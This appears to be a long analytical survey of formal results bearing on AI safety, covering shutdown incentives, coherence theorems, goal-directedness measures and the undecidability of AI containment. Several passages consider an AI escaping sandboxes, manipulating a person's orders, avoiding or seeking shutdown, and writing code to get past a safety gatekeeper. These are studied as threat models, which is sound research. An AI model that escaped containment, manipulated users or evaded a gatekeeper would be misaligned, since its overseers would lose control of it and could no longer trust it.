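*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) drops the requirement that the agent should not seek its own shutdown. It proposes making shutdown the AI system's main goal, with useful work as a second choice. In Carey's game, a large reward for shutting down left the human with nothing, because the working robot shut down too. Conitzer avoids this by putting the off button outside a sandbox that only a dangerously capable system could escape. Weaker systems can't reach the button, so they do useful work instead. A second, much stronger sandbox surrounds the first.

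He describes a system by a list of scores for its different capabilities, and calls the list dangerous if it would allow the system to do something like escape the outer sandbox or manipulate people. His informal theorem is that nobody will ever create a system with dangerous capabilities, provided that for every dangerous level there is a lower one such that:

- any system at or above the lower level can escape the inner sandbox,
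- developers will try a system between the two levels, and finish evaluating it, before they build anything stronger,
- that system will immediately escape the inner sandbox and press the button, and
- the developers will then stop building stronger systems.

The proof takes one sentence. Before systems reached a dangerous level, developers would have tried one that pressed its button, and then they would have stopped. A proof assistant would add almost nothing, because the assumptions contain nearly the whole argument. The first requires the sandbox's designers to foresee every dangerous capability. The second rules out sudden jumps in capability. The third assumes that the system pursues exactly the goal its developers gave it, which is a large part of what alignment researchers are trying to achieve. The fourth assumes that developers would stop after a shutdown, but they might strengthen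 the inner sandbox and try again.

Conitzer calls the assumptions "rather strong" and says the exercise is meant to show how hard it is to make the scheme foolproof. It does show this, since a critic can now say which of the four assumptions they reject.

### A formula that survived pizza and rewarded garbage

Max Harms tried to define the broad disposition directly. His formula multiplies two factors: how much the AI system increases the power of the person it serves, compared with doing nothing, and how similar that person's values are to what they would have been if the system had done nothing. The second factor is meant to discourage brainwashing.

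Power here means that a person's orders make the world better by their own lights. Suppose Alice orders a meal. Let $f(v', v)$ be the meal she gets if her true values are $v'$ but her order expresses the values $v$. If orders perfectly reveal the values behind them, Harms's measure becomes

$$\text{power} = \mathbb{E}_{v,v'}\big[\,v(f(v',v)) - v(f(v',v'))\,\big],$$

where $v$ and $v'$ are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The first term scores the meal when the order expresses $v$, and the second scores it when the order expresses $v'$. Both scores are by the standards of $v$. The true values are the same in both terms, so a servant who ignores orders and reads Alice's mind gives her no power.

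A reader asked why the AI system wouldn't manipulate Alice's orders while leaving her values alone. If pizza is the easiest meal to provide, the system could get her to order pizza every time. Harms replied that her orders would then no longer depend on her values, so the two terms would be equal, her power would be 0, and the system would gain nothing by manipulating her orders.

It failed another one, which Harms found while working through a toy problem at the same reader's request. Suppose Alice is equally likely to prefer pizza or cake. Her favourite is worth 1 to her, the other dish 0, and a plate of garbage −10.

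| What the AI system does | Alice's power |
|---|---|
| Serves whatever she orders | 0.5 |
| Makes her order pizza every time | 0 |
| Serves garbage if her order matches her true taste, and otherwise serves the order | 5.5 |

The third policy scores best because the second term is subtracted. In that term the order always matches the true values, so the meal is always garbage, and subtracting its value of −10 adds 10 to the score. Worse garbage would add even more. In the first term the order differs from the true values half the time, and in those cases the system serves exactly what was ordered. But a real Alice orders what she likes, so this policy would serve her garbage every time.

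Removing the second term would fix this case, but Harms doubts the definition would then work. When an order is ambiguous, the system could fall back on whatever most possible sets of values would favour, which might include gathering power for itself. Harms had warned from the start that the formula was "assuredly wrong", but as far as he knows, none of the researchers who read it had noticed that it rewarded ruinous outcomes. He has since withdrawn the formula.

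## Theorems about goal-directedness and coherence

The sure-loss argument is the usual defence for assuming a maximizing agent in theorems about power and shutdown. According to this argument, a capable agent will behave as if it maximized a utility function, because otherwise it will lose things it cares about. Omohundro made the argument in 2007 and 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI later developed it. In this debate, an agent is *coherent* if its choices fit some utility function. The *Coherence Arguments* index page on LessWrong, which hosted much of the debate, lists Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* and two posts against the inference, Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* and Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*.

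### Four axioms and a utility function

The central result is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns an agent's preferences between lotteries and has four axioms:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if $p$ is at least as good as $q$, and $q$ is at least as good as $r$, then $p$ is at least as good as $r$.
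- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers $p$ to $q$ and $q$ to $r$, then some gamble between $p$ and $r$ is better than $q$, and another is worse than $q$.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers $p$ to $q$, it also prefers a 60% chance of $p$ to a 60% chance of $q$, whatever it gets the other 40% of the time. The same holds for every other percentage above zero.

An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if some utility function $u$ represents its preferences. Writing $p \succsim q$ for "$p$ is at least as good as $q$", this means that for all lotteries $p$ and $q$,

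$$p \succsim q \iff \sum_x p(x)\,u(x) \;\ge\; \sum_x q(x)\,u(x).$$

The proof constructs $u$ from the agent's preferences between gambles. Suppose a kitchen robot ranks coffee first, tea second and water last. The proof assigns coffee a utility of 1 and water a utility of 0. By continuity, the robot is indifferent between guaranteed tea and some gamble between coffee and water. If the gamble gives a 40% chance of coffee, tea gets a utility of 0.4. Independence then extends these utilities to every other lottery. They are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, so utilities of 5, 2 and 0 would represent the same preferences.

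The theorem doesn't imply that capable agents satisfy the axioms, or that an agent loses anything by violating them. People usually support those claims with money-pump arguments.

### A money pump

Suppose a robot prefers coffee to tea, tea to juice and juice to coffee, and will pay 1 to swap any drink for one it prefers. It has a cup of tea and 30 in cash. A trader sells it coffee for the tea plus 1, then juice for the coffee plus 1, then tea for the juice plus 1. The robot now has its tea back and 27 in cash. After ten rounds it has the same cup of tea and no money.

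The robot accepted each trade but ended up worse off by its own standards, since it would rather have tea and 30 than tea and nothing. A strategy is *dominated* if another available strategy is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none. A robot that ranked the drinks consistently would have stopped trading after two swaps at most.

This pump supports only transitivity. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives a money-pump argument for each of the four axioms, but his arguments for transitivity, continuity and independence assume complete preferences. The case for utility maximization therefore depends heavily on completeness, the axiom Thornley wants to drop to build agents that accept shutdown.

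### An agent with gaps in its preferences

Thornley argues that no theorem shows that an agent must maximize expected utility or else risk pursuing a dominated strategy. He goes through the theorems that people cite as proof that it must.

| Theorem | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | The four axioms are equivalent to maximizing expected utility | Any mention of dominated strategies |
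| Savage | A similar result that also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | Any mention of dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose beliefs break certain rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms work like probabilities | Any constraint on preferences |
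| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility under probabilities that rule nothing out | An argument for completeness and transitivity, which it assumes |

Money-pump arguments involve dominated strategies, but they aren't theorems, because they depend on assumptions about how an agent would respond to a series of offers. Thornley rejects one such assumption, used in an argument for completeness that goes back to the philosopher Ruth Chang.

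Suppose a robot has no preference between making coffee and tidying the kitchen, even if the coffee comes with a biscuit. Thornley calls this kind of incompleteness a *preferential gap*. The robot can take coffee with a biscuit now, or move on to a choice between tidying and plain coffee. Its preferences allow it to move on, and then to choose plain coffee. If it does both, it ends up with plain coffee when it could have had coffee with a biscuit, which it prefers.

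But its preferences don't force it to do both. Thornley suggests that such an agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After passing up coffee with a biscuit, the robot would tidy the kitchen. He argues that this rule protects an agent from every money pump for completeness, and that it never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided the agent knows which choices are coming and can plan ahead.

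One reply is that an agent following this rule will look from the outside as if it had complete preferences. Once the robot has turned down coffee with a biscuit, it will always choose tidying over plain coffee. The reply is right about that choice, but if someone offers coffee with a biscuit again, the rule still allows the robot to take it or tidy. An agent that remembers a long history of refusals would have fewer choices where the rule allows either option, so anyone relying on preference gaps for safety should test agents after long use as well as at the start.

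Another reply is that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly. On a looser definition, any theorem counts if it derives some kind of consistency from the avoidance of self-defeating behaviour. Thornley answers, correctly, that the looser definition doesn't help show that advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility. The definition matters less than whether highly capable agents can have incomplete preferences. Thornley's critics have asked for a concrete example of such an agent that is intelligent, powerful and economically useful. The small agents that Cullen and colleagues trained to collect coins show only that such preferences can be trained.

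### Any behaviour maximizes some utility function

Shah points out that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, so being a utility maximizer doesn't make an agent goal-directed. This objection would hold even if every agent satisfied all four axioms. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* summarizes the same objection.

Let a *history* be a complete record of what happens and what the agent does. Take any policy and define

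$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in history } h \text{ fits the policy,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An agent that follows the policy is certain to get the maximum utility of 1. This works for a robot that only twitches. It also works for the robot in the money pump. If its policy is to accept every trade, a history of 30 accepted trades has utility 1, so it has lost nothing as measured by $U$. The pump shows a loss only if the robot's preferences concern drinks and money.

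The utility function has to score whole histories. Suppose it instead gave one point for each step that fits the policy, and the policy is to press the off switch on the third step. A robot that follows the policy would get 3 points, but one that stays on at the third step and then fits the policy for another ten steps would get 12, so following the policy would not maximize the score.

When nothing is left to chance, the agent's behaviour produces a single history $h$, and the result takes a few lines in Lean:

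```lean
theorem any_history_is_best {H : Type*} (h : H) :
    ∃ U : H → ℝ, ∀ h', h' ≠ h → U h' < U h := by
  classical
  exact ⟨fun x => if x = h then 1 else 0, fun h' hne => by simp [hne]⟩
```

For any history $h$, some utility function ranks $h$ strictly above all others. The theorem has no hypothesis about the agent, so it can't be used to distinguish a dangerous planner from a twitching robot.

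Shah adds a more intuitive reason for doubt. In a world without chance, the continuity and independence axioms impose no constraints, so the theorem requires little more than a consistent ranking of outcomes. It would be strange if that alone made an AI system dangerous, since the danger depends on *which* outcomes the system ranks highest.

Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. That connection may be simplicity. The function $U$ above is as complicated as the policy, because it has to specify what the agent does in every situation. The goal "make as much coffee as possible" is much shorter and still predicts a great deal about an agent's behavior. Real AI systems have limited memory and can't store a separate instruction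 for every possible history, so they must rely on some shorter description. But that description need not be a goal, since "twitch at every step" is also short.

Other defenders argue that training would remove a preference for histories full of circular trades, because developers usually grade AI systems on results, and a system that kept paying to return to where it started would get poor grades. Shah agrees that there are good reasons to expect goal-directed AI systems, and this may be the best of them. But it is an empirical claim about training, and the conclusion that people had drawn from the theorem depends on it.

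Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence arguments give some reason to expect a push towards goals, which is a weaker claim than entailment. This fits the money pump, since an agent that notices its losses has a reason to fix the preferences that caused them. But every agent is already coherent in Shah's sense, so the push has to be towards a utility function about something narrower, such as how much money the agent ends up with. Grace's claim therefore also needs a premise about what agents care about.

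The utility theorem still gives a good reason to model an agent as an expected-utility maximizer if the agent cares about outcomes, faces uncertainty and has complete preferences. Tarsney's power theorems start from this model.

### A Lean version that excludes every preference

Researchers have machine-checked the utility theorem in Isabelle and Lean. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) presents a Lean 4 version and applies it to AI alignment. The paper describes this work as a rigorous foundation for aligned AI systems, but one of its axioms, as printed, has a serious mistake.

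The usual continuity axiom applies when $q$ is strictly between $p$ and $r$. Li's version applies whenever $p$ is at least as good as $q$, $q$ is at least as good as $r$, and $p$ is strictly better than $r$. It then requires some gamble between $p$ and $r$ to be strictly better than $q$. Li presents this wording as more precise than the textbook one.

However, it allows $q$ to be $p$ itself. Let $p$ be coffee, with utility 5, and $r$ be tea, with utility 2. The axiom then requires some gamble between coffee and tea to be strictly better than coffee. A gamble with probability $\alpha$ of coffee has expected utility $2 + 3\alpha$, which is below 5 whenever $\alpha < 1$. Independence also rules out such a gamble. Li derives this separately as Claim 5.1, which states that an agent prefers the better of two lotteries to any mixture of them.

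The axioms therefore contradict each other if the agent prefers any lottery to another, so only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries can satisfy them. Li's existence theorem is true of that agent, because a utility function that gives every outcome 0 represents total indifference. The proof is valid and can pass the kernel's check, but the theorem doesn't cover agents with preferences, which are the ones people would want to apply it to.

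Requiring strict preferences between $p$, $q$ and $r$ is enough to restore the usual axiom, and nobody doubts the 1944 theorem. Li reports checking that preferences based on expected utility satisfy all the axioms, but the listing proves only independence. Trying to prove continuity for a robot that prefers coffee to tea would have exposed the problem immediately.

### What the alignment code proves

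Li then defines an AI system with aligned preferences. In Lean, this definition is a *structure*, a list of things that anyone giving an example must supply. Because the list includes the faulty continuity axiom, the only AI system that qualifies is indifferent between making coffee and burning the house down. The definition would have other problems even if the continuity axiom were repaired.

Li explains the *deference principle* as a requirement that the AI system respect clear human preferences. The code is:

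$$\big(\forall r,\; \text{human}(p, r) \to \text{human}(q, r)\big) \to \text{AI}(p, q),$$

where $\text{human}(p,r)$ means that the human ranks $p$ at least as high as $r$. The part in brackets means that $q$ beats everything $p$ beats, so the human likes $q$ at least as much as $p$. The code then requires the AI system to rank $p$ at least as high as $q$, which is the wrong way round. If Alice prefers coffee to tea, the AI system must either prefer tea or be indifferent. When the human's preferences are complete and transitive, every strict preference of the AI system is the opposite of the human's. Li's explanation in the appendix has $p$ and $q$ in the right order, so someone who reads only the prose will miss the mistake.

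The *safety constraint* is supposed to make the AI system avoid catastrophes, but an AI system that ranks catastrophe highest satisfies it. The constraint requires that for any lottery $p$ with some chance of catastrophe, there is a lottery $q$ that the AI system ranks at least as high as $p$. Every lottery ranks at least as high as itself, so $q$ can be $p$. Requiring $q$ to rank strictly higher would not be enough either, because the AI system could still rank coffee first, catastrophe second and tea last.

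Li also reports a proof that reward models, which learn a utility function from people's choices, will have complete and transitive preferences if the data contain at least one comparison, no comparison appears in both directions, and the model fits the data. In the code, however, this is an axiom, and Li acknowledges in the appendix that it has no proof. A comment in the code describes the second condition as ruling out cycles, but a cycle of coffee over tea, tea over juice and juice over coffee would satisfy it.

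The axiom is unnecessary for a model that ranks lotteries by expected utility. Expected utilities are real numbers, and "at least as large as" is complete and transitive on real numbers, whatever the data. But in Li's definition this ranking is only a default, which a Lean user can replace with any other relation. A model whose relation contains only the comparison that coffee is at least as good as tea, and whose data consist of that same comparison, meets all the conditions, so the axiom implies that its preferences are complete. They aren't, because the relation doesn't rank tea as at least as good as itself. Like the miscopied version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the axiom therefore makes it possible to prove anything in Lean.

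Other parts of the code are placeholders. A function that should construct a utility function from preferences returns 0 for every outcome, as noted in its comments. The paper's example applies it to a program that compares lotteries over four company shares and always ranks the first lottery at least as high as the second. This amounts to indifference between all lotteries, so 0 for every share is correct, but the comment giving the expected output lists 0.85 for Apple, 0.72 for Microsoft and 0.65 for Google. The text also mentions a theorem named `verified_regret_bound`, but the listings neither include it nor define regret.

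One theorem in the paper avoids these problems. It shows, without using the faulty axiom, that preferences based on expected utility satisfy independence. The result is correct and well known, but it has no particular connection to alignment.

### Measuring how goal-directed a policy is

If every policy maximizes something, a useful theory of goal-directedness needs to explain why some policies do so in a more interesting way. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a score for how well a given utility function $U$ predicts a policy $\pi$. A goal-directed agent may be bad at reaching its goal, so the method considers every level of expected utility that an agent could achieve. For each level, it takes the policy that achieves exactly that level and is otherwise as random as possible. Let $\Pi_U$ be the set of these policies. The *maximum entropy goal-directedness* of $\pi$ is

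$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi'(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right].$$

For each action the agent takes, the formula compares its probability under $\pi'$ with its probability under a uniformly random choice among the $|A|$ available actions. With base-2 logarithms, the score is in bits.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right once, and the cheese is on the right. A mouse that always goes right scores 1 bit for the goal of getting cheese, and one that goes right 90% of the time scores about 0.53 bits. A mouse that tosses a coin scores 0 for this goal and for every other utility function. This is an improvement on Shah's construction, where even random behaviour counts as maximizing. A mouse that always goes left also scores 1 bit, because the measure allows any level of success, including the lowest. *Measuring Goal-Directedness*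 acknowledges that someone might prefer to give such a mouse a negative score.

The trivial representation is still partly a problem for this measure. Suppose the mouse can also choose to walk or run, which gives it four actions, and it always runs to the right. For the goal of getting cheese it scores 1 bit, because that goal doesn't predict whether it walks or runs. For a utility function that rewards only running to the right, it scores 2 bits, the maximum. Anyone who searches all utility functions for the highest score will therefore find that a mouse with any fixed habit is perfectly goal-directed towards that habit. The search is informative only if they first restrict it to functions that look like goals, such as functions of where the cheese ends up.

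### What a capable agent's choices reveal

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) start from an agent's competence instead of assuming the utility axioms, which they note current AI systems violate. In *General agents contain world models*, they prove that any agent able to achieve enough different goals must have learned to predict its environment.

The environment is an MDP with finitely many states and no rewards or discounting, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal, such as reaching a state eventually or at the next step. A goal can also be a sequence of goals, whose length is its *depth*, or a set of alternatives. The agent has a failure rate $\delta$ if, for every goal of depth at most $n$, its probability of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible.

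The proof uses bets. Suppose a coffee machine works 70% of the time, and an observer who has never seen it wants to infer this rate from a robot's choices. The observer gives the robot a goal with two alternatives: lift your left arm, then get *at most* $k$ coffees from ten presses of the button, or lift your right arm, then get *more than* $k$. When $k$ is 6, "more than 6" has a probability of 0.65, so a perfect robot lifts its right arm. When $k$ is 7, "more than 7" has a probability of 0.38, so it lifts its left. The observer sees the switch at 7 and estimates the probability as 7/10. A robot with a failure rate of 50% might switch at 6 or 8 instead, but it can't switch any further from 7.

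Writing $P$ for any transition probability and $\hat{P}$ for the estimate, the theorem is that

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For the coffee machine, goals of depth 101 give an error of at most 0.065 if the robot is perfect, and at most 0.092 if its failure rate is 50%. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model of its environment if it maintains its success rate on deep enough goals.

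The bound is much weaker for rare events. If the machine starts a fire once in a thousand uses, the error for a perfect robot at the same depth could be 0.0045, more than four times the probability. A very capable robot could therefore have a badly wrong estimate of how often the machine starts fires. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting a model from an agent and using it to check whether the agent's plans are safe, but the weak bound limits this use.

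They also prove that the result holds only for agents that plan ahead. An agent that is optimal only for goals about the next step need not have a model. One can infer from its choices which action makes an outcome more likely, but cannot bound how likely that outcome is.

In an experiment with agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of them. The estimates were still accurate on average, and they improved at about the rate in the theorem as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

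*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the assumptions that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and that it never acts at random. For random agents, the failure rate has to be below ½. This is because, in the bets, a robot that tosses a coin to choose which arm to lift, and then does its best, always has at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choice of arm reveals nothing. With a failure rate of 10%, the robot has to lift its left arm at least 74% of the time when $k$ is 7. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

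In both papers, "contain" means only that the probabilities can be inferred from the agent's choices, as an estimate of who will win can be inferred from a bookmaker's odds. As Richens and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent has goals of its own, because someone else supplies every goal. But the theorem does avoid the weakness that Shah found in the utility theorem, because it doesn't apply to a robot that twitches at random. Such a robot maximizes some utility function but can't achieve a wide range of goals.

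### The good regulator theorem

An older theorem, from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), is famous for a similar conclusion about regulators, such as thermostats, that respond to a system to control an outcome. The claim in the abstract is narrower than the title: a regulator that is as successful *and as simple* as possible must be "isomorphic with the system being regulated".

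The proof supports an even weaker claim. As Richens and colleagues explain, it shows that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes the outcome as predictable as possible must respond to each state of the system in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby count this set of responses as a model.

Suppose a toaster can detect whether the bread is white, brown or rye, and has three settings. If settings 2 and 3 both turn white bread golden, a toaster that alternates between them for white bread does as well as one that always uses setting 2, but it is needlessly complicated, so the theorem doesn't cover it. If setting 2 turns every kind of bread golden, the simplest successful toaster always uses setting 2. That toaster counts as a "model" of the bread even though it ignores the bread. A toaster that burns every slice to the same shade of black is also a perfect regulator in this sense, because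 the outcome is fully predictable.

John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) calls the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper possibly the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* says the paper has more than 1,700 citations and describes it as hard to read and unclear about exactly what it shows. A proof assistant would have forced Conant and Ashby to state their theorem exactly, but they could still have given the paper the same title.

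## Proofs that AI safety is undecidable

Misleading titles are also a problem for a family of theorems about checking whether AI systems are safe. The theorems show that no single procedure can correctly sort every possible program into safe and unsafe. They are correct, have short proofs, and are easy to formalize, but people often read them as the much stronger claim that nobody can establish that a particular AI system is safe.

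### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs stop, such as one that prints 0 and exits, and others run forever. The *halting problem* is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program would eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can always do this in finite time, which makes the problem *undecidable*.

A common version of the proof supposes that an algorithm can decide whether any program stops on a given input. Someone could then write a contrary program that takes the code of any program and uses the algorithm to check whether that program would stop when given its own code. The contrary program loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. When the contrary program receives its own code, the algorithm's answer is therefore wrong, so the algorithm can't exist.

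Running a program for long enough will confirm that it halts, if it does, but no amount of running can confirm that it never halts, since it might still stop at the next step. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, point out that safety has the same form as never halting. One harmful run proves that a program is unsafe, but no list of harmless runs proves that it is safe.

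Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends Turing's result to properties of the function a program computes, meaning its output for each input. If some programs compute a function with a certain property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its function has that property. The Open Logic Project's *rice theorem* contrasts this with questions about a program's text. An algorithm can decide whether a program has more than 22 lines, but not whether it ever outputs an even number.

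### From halting to harm

Rice's theorem doesn't quite cover harm, because harm depends on what a program does along the way. A robot that floods the kitchen and then outputs 0 computes the same function as one that only outputs 0. Proofs about harm therefore usually start from the halting problem:

1. Suppose a checker can always tell whether a given program, run on a given input, will harm anyone.
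2. Take any program $T$ and input $I$ for which you want to know whether $T$ stops.
3. Write a new program that runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation, where it can't affect anything, and then floods the kitchen.
4. The new program does harm if and only if $T$ stops on $I$.
5. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether $T$ stops. Since this works for every $T$ and $I$, the checker would solve the halting problem, so it can't exist.

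Nobody has to run the new program. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) use this argument in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* to prove Theorem 1, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program on that input will harm humans.

To apply the theorem to a superintelligence, they assume that its program can simulate any other program, that its input can be anything such a simulator accepts, and that its programming language includes an operation that harms humans. They conclude that "the containment problem is incomputable". They define containment as a control strategy that blocks the machine when it would do harm and allows it to act otherwise, so a strategy that blocks everything doesn't count, even though it would prevent all harm.

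The assumption is too weak to support a conclusion about any particular machine. Suppose a kitchen robot will simulate any program a guest gives it and show the result on a screen. Its programming language has an instruction for opening the taps, but its own code never uses that instruction, and nothing in the simulation can operate the taps. The robot meets the assumption as worded, yet it provably never floods the kitchen. The conclusion holds for a robot that lets guests' programs control the taps, because predicting what it will do means predicting what any program will do. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, makes the similar point that developers could design an AI system not to run arbitrary subroutines.

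Alfonseca and colleagues note that the halting theorem does not rule out predicting some programs. The Max Planck Society titled its press release *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, without that qualification, although the text attributes to them only the result that no *single* algorithm can determine whether an AI would do harm.

### A gatekeeper with two rulebooks

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides, from the code, whether each may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones. Every verdict must come with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The programs are written in a fixed language that can express any computation, and they have no limit on time or memory.

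His Theorem 1 states that, for each of three requirements, there is no pair of such rulebooks in which one covers exactly the permitted programs and the other covers exactly the forbidden ones.

| Requirement | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can certificates cover every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: never perform a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality: publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
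| Response: eventually answer every request | No | No |

The safety row follows from the argument about flooding the kitchen. A certificate of violation is the number of steps after which the program performs the forbidden operation. Leaks are harder to certify because a report that ended early looks the same as one that is still being written. For the response property, an unanswered request might get an answer later, and a program that has answered a thousand requests might not answer the next.

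He also shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook fails to approve. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A rulebook that never approves an unsafe program can't approve this one, so the search never ends and the program does no harm. The program is only a fixed amount longer than the code that checks the rulebook's certificates.

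Programs like this have to be written on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. Of those whose behaviour he could determine, about 1.6% were unsafe, and watching for 128 steps caught all of the unsafe ones. This is some reassurance about programs that are unsafe by accident, but much less about an AI system that writes code to get past its gatekeeper.

A time limit makes all three requirements decidable, since the gatekeeper can run each program until time is up. But any checker that is always right must, for some programs, take about as long as running them. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle the halting theorem doesn't apply to them, but the same problem arises. A machine with $m$ bits of memory has $2^m$ possible states, far too many to check one by one.

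### What Lean's library already contains

Rice's theorem is in Mathlib, on the page *Computability theory and the halting problem*. The Lean version is about a set $C$ of functions. If an algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function the program computes is in $C$, and $C$ contains at least one computable function, then $C$ contains all computable functions.

The library also includes the undecidability of halting, and *Formalizing Computability Theory via Partial Recursive Functions* (Carneiro, 2019) describes the proof in Lean. Formalized Formal Logic's copy of the page, *Computability theory and the halting problem*, also lists the result that no algorithm can confirm every case of *not* halting. Pérez-Acle's result about safe programs depends on this second result. Rice's theorem has also been checked in other proof assistants, including Rocq (formerly Coq), where *A Constructive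 Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (Brossard, 2026) gives a version.

The programs in Mathlib turn numbers into numbers and cannot take actions such as opening a tap. A Lean version of the harm theorem would therefore need a model of actions and the short program from step 3, but the difficult mathematics is already machine-checked. The disagreement is about what the theorem implies for AI systems that people might build.

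### The order of the quantifiers

Let $V$ be an algorithm that gives verdicts on programs. The undecidability theorems have the form

$$\neg\,\exists V\;\forall p:\; V \text{ gives the right verdict on } p.$$

No single $V$ works for every program $p$. If the quantifiers change places, so that each program may have its own algorithm, the claim becomes

$$\forall p\;\exists V:\; V \text{ gives the right verdict on } p,$$

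which is true for a trivial reason. If $p$ is safe, an algorithm that calls every program safe is right about $p$, and if $p$ is unsafe, one that calls every program unsafe is right. With Mathlib loaded, Lean can check this in a few lines:

```lean
theorem right_about_one {P : Type*} [Primcodable P] (Safe : P → Prop) (p : P) :
    ∃ V : P → Bool, Computable V ∧ (V p = true ↔ Safe p) := by
  classical
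  exact ⟨fun _ => decide (Safe p), Computable.const _, by simp⟩
```

This doesn't help a developer who doesn't know which of the two algorithms to trust. The developer needs a useful program and a *proof* that it is safe, and the undecidability theorems don't rule that out. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) concludes from Rice's theorem that guarantees of "aligned" behaviour "can never be total". That is correct for a tool that has to judge every program, but not for a guarantee about one program.

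Reading the code is enough to prove that a program that only prints 0 is safe. The proof for a program that runs forever needs an *invariant*, a property that is true at the start, remains true after every step and rules out harm. Suppose a robot fills a kettle that starts empty and overflows above 10 cups. At each step, the robot adds a cup if the kettle holds fewer than 8, and otherwise empties it. "The kettle holds at most 8 cups" is true at the start, remains true after each step and rules out an overflow. As Kang and Kim explain, these three facts cover every step of an endless run, by induction.

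Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of containment with *busy beavers*, the small programs that write the most symbols before stopping. For machines with five internal states, they report that about 40 cases were still unsettled. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, have since settled them all with a Coq proof that determines whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines stops. Algorithms that each handle a large family of machines decided all but 13, which needed individual proofs. We therefore know whether each of these machines stops, even though the halting problem is undecidable in general.

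It can still be very hard to determine whether a single program ever stops. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 744-state machine that runs forever if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Until November 2026, nobody could have certified a robot that runs this machine and floods the kitchen if the machine stops. Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis shows that the robot is harmless. A 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If ZF is consistent, the machine never stops, but ZF can't prove that it never stops. Some safe programs therefore have no safety proof in a given system, though a developer has little reason to build a robot around one of them.

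### Running only programs that come with proofs

A gatekeeper can reject every program it can't verify. The condition for this to work, given by Pérez-Acle's Theorem 4, is that an algorithm can decide membership in some set of programs that contains everything the gatekeeper must admit and nothing forbidden. The set can leave out any number of other safe programs. eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel, already works this way and runs only programs its verifier can prove safe. With *proof-carrying code*, each program arrives with its own safety proof, which is usually much easier to check than to find.

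Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose this for AI on a far larger scale in *Provably safe systems* (2023). Data-centre chips would run only AI programs that have a safety certificate, and DNA synthesis machines would operate only with a proof of safety.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) recommends building AI systems from parts with proven properties. A standard neural network performs a fixed amount of computation for each input, so it always stops, and in principle someone could test every input. For inputs of 1,000 characters at 8 bits each, that means $2^{8000}$ tests, or about $10^{2408}$. It takes less computation to run each output through a judging program and replace any bad output with a harmless default. The combined system then provably never produces an output that the judge rejects, but the usefulness of this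 proof depends on how well the judge identifies bad outputs. If the network runs in a loop as an agent, developers also have to ensure that the loop ends, or the halting problem applies again.

### Whether useful AI systems could have proofs

Alfonseca and colleagues reply that restricted, verifiable programs can't help with superintelligence. They argue that a system that tackles epidemics or climate change would have to be written in a language that can express any computation, and would have to take the state of the world as input. Neither feature rules out a proof of safety. A program that prints 0 can be written in such a language, and an invariant can cover every possible input. Their argument also needs the premise that solving these problems requires a system whose dangerous actions depend on computations that nobody can analyse.

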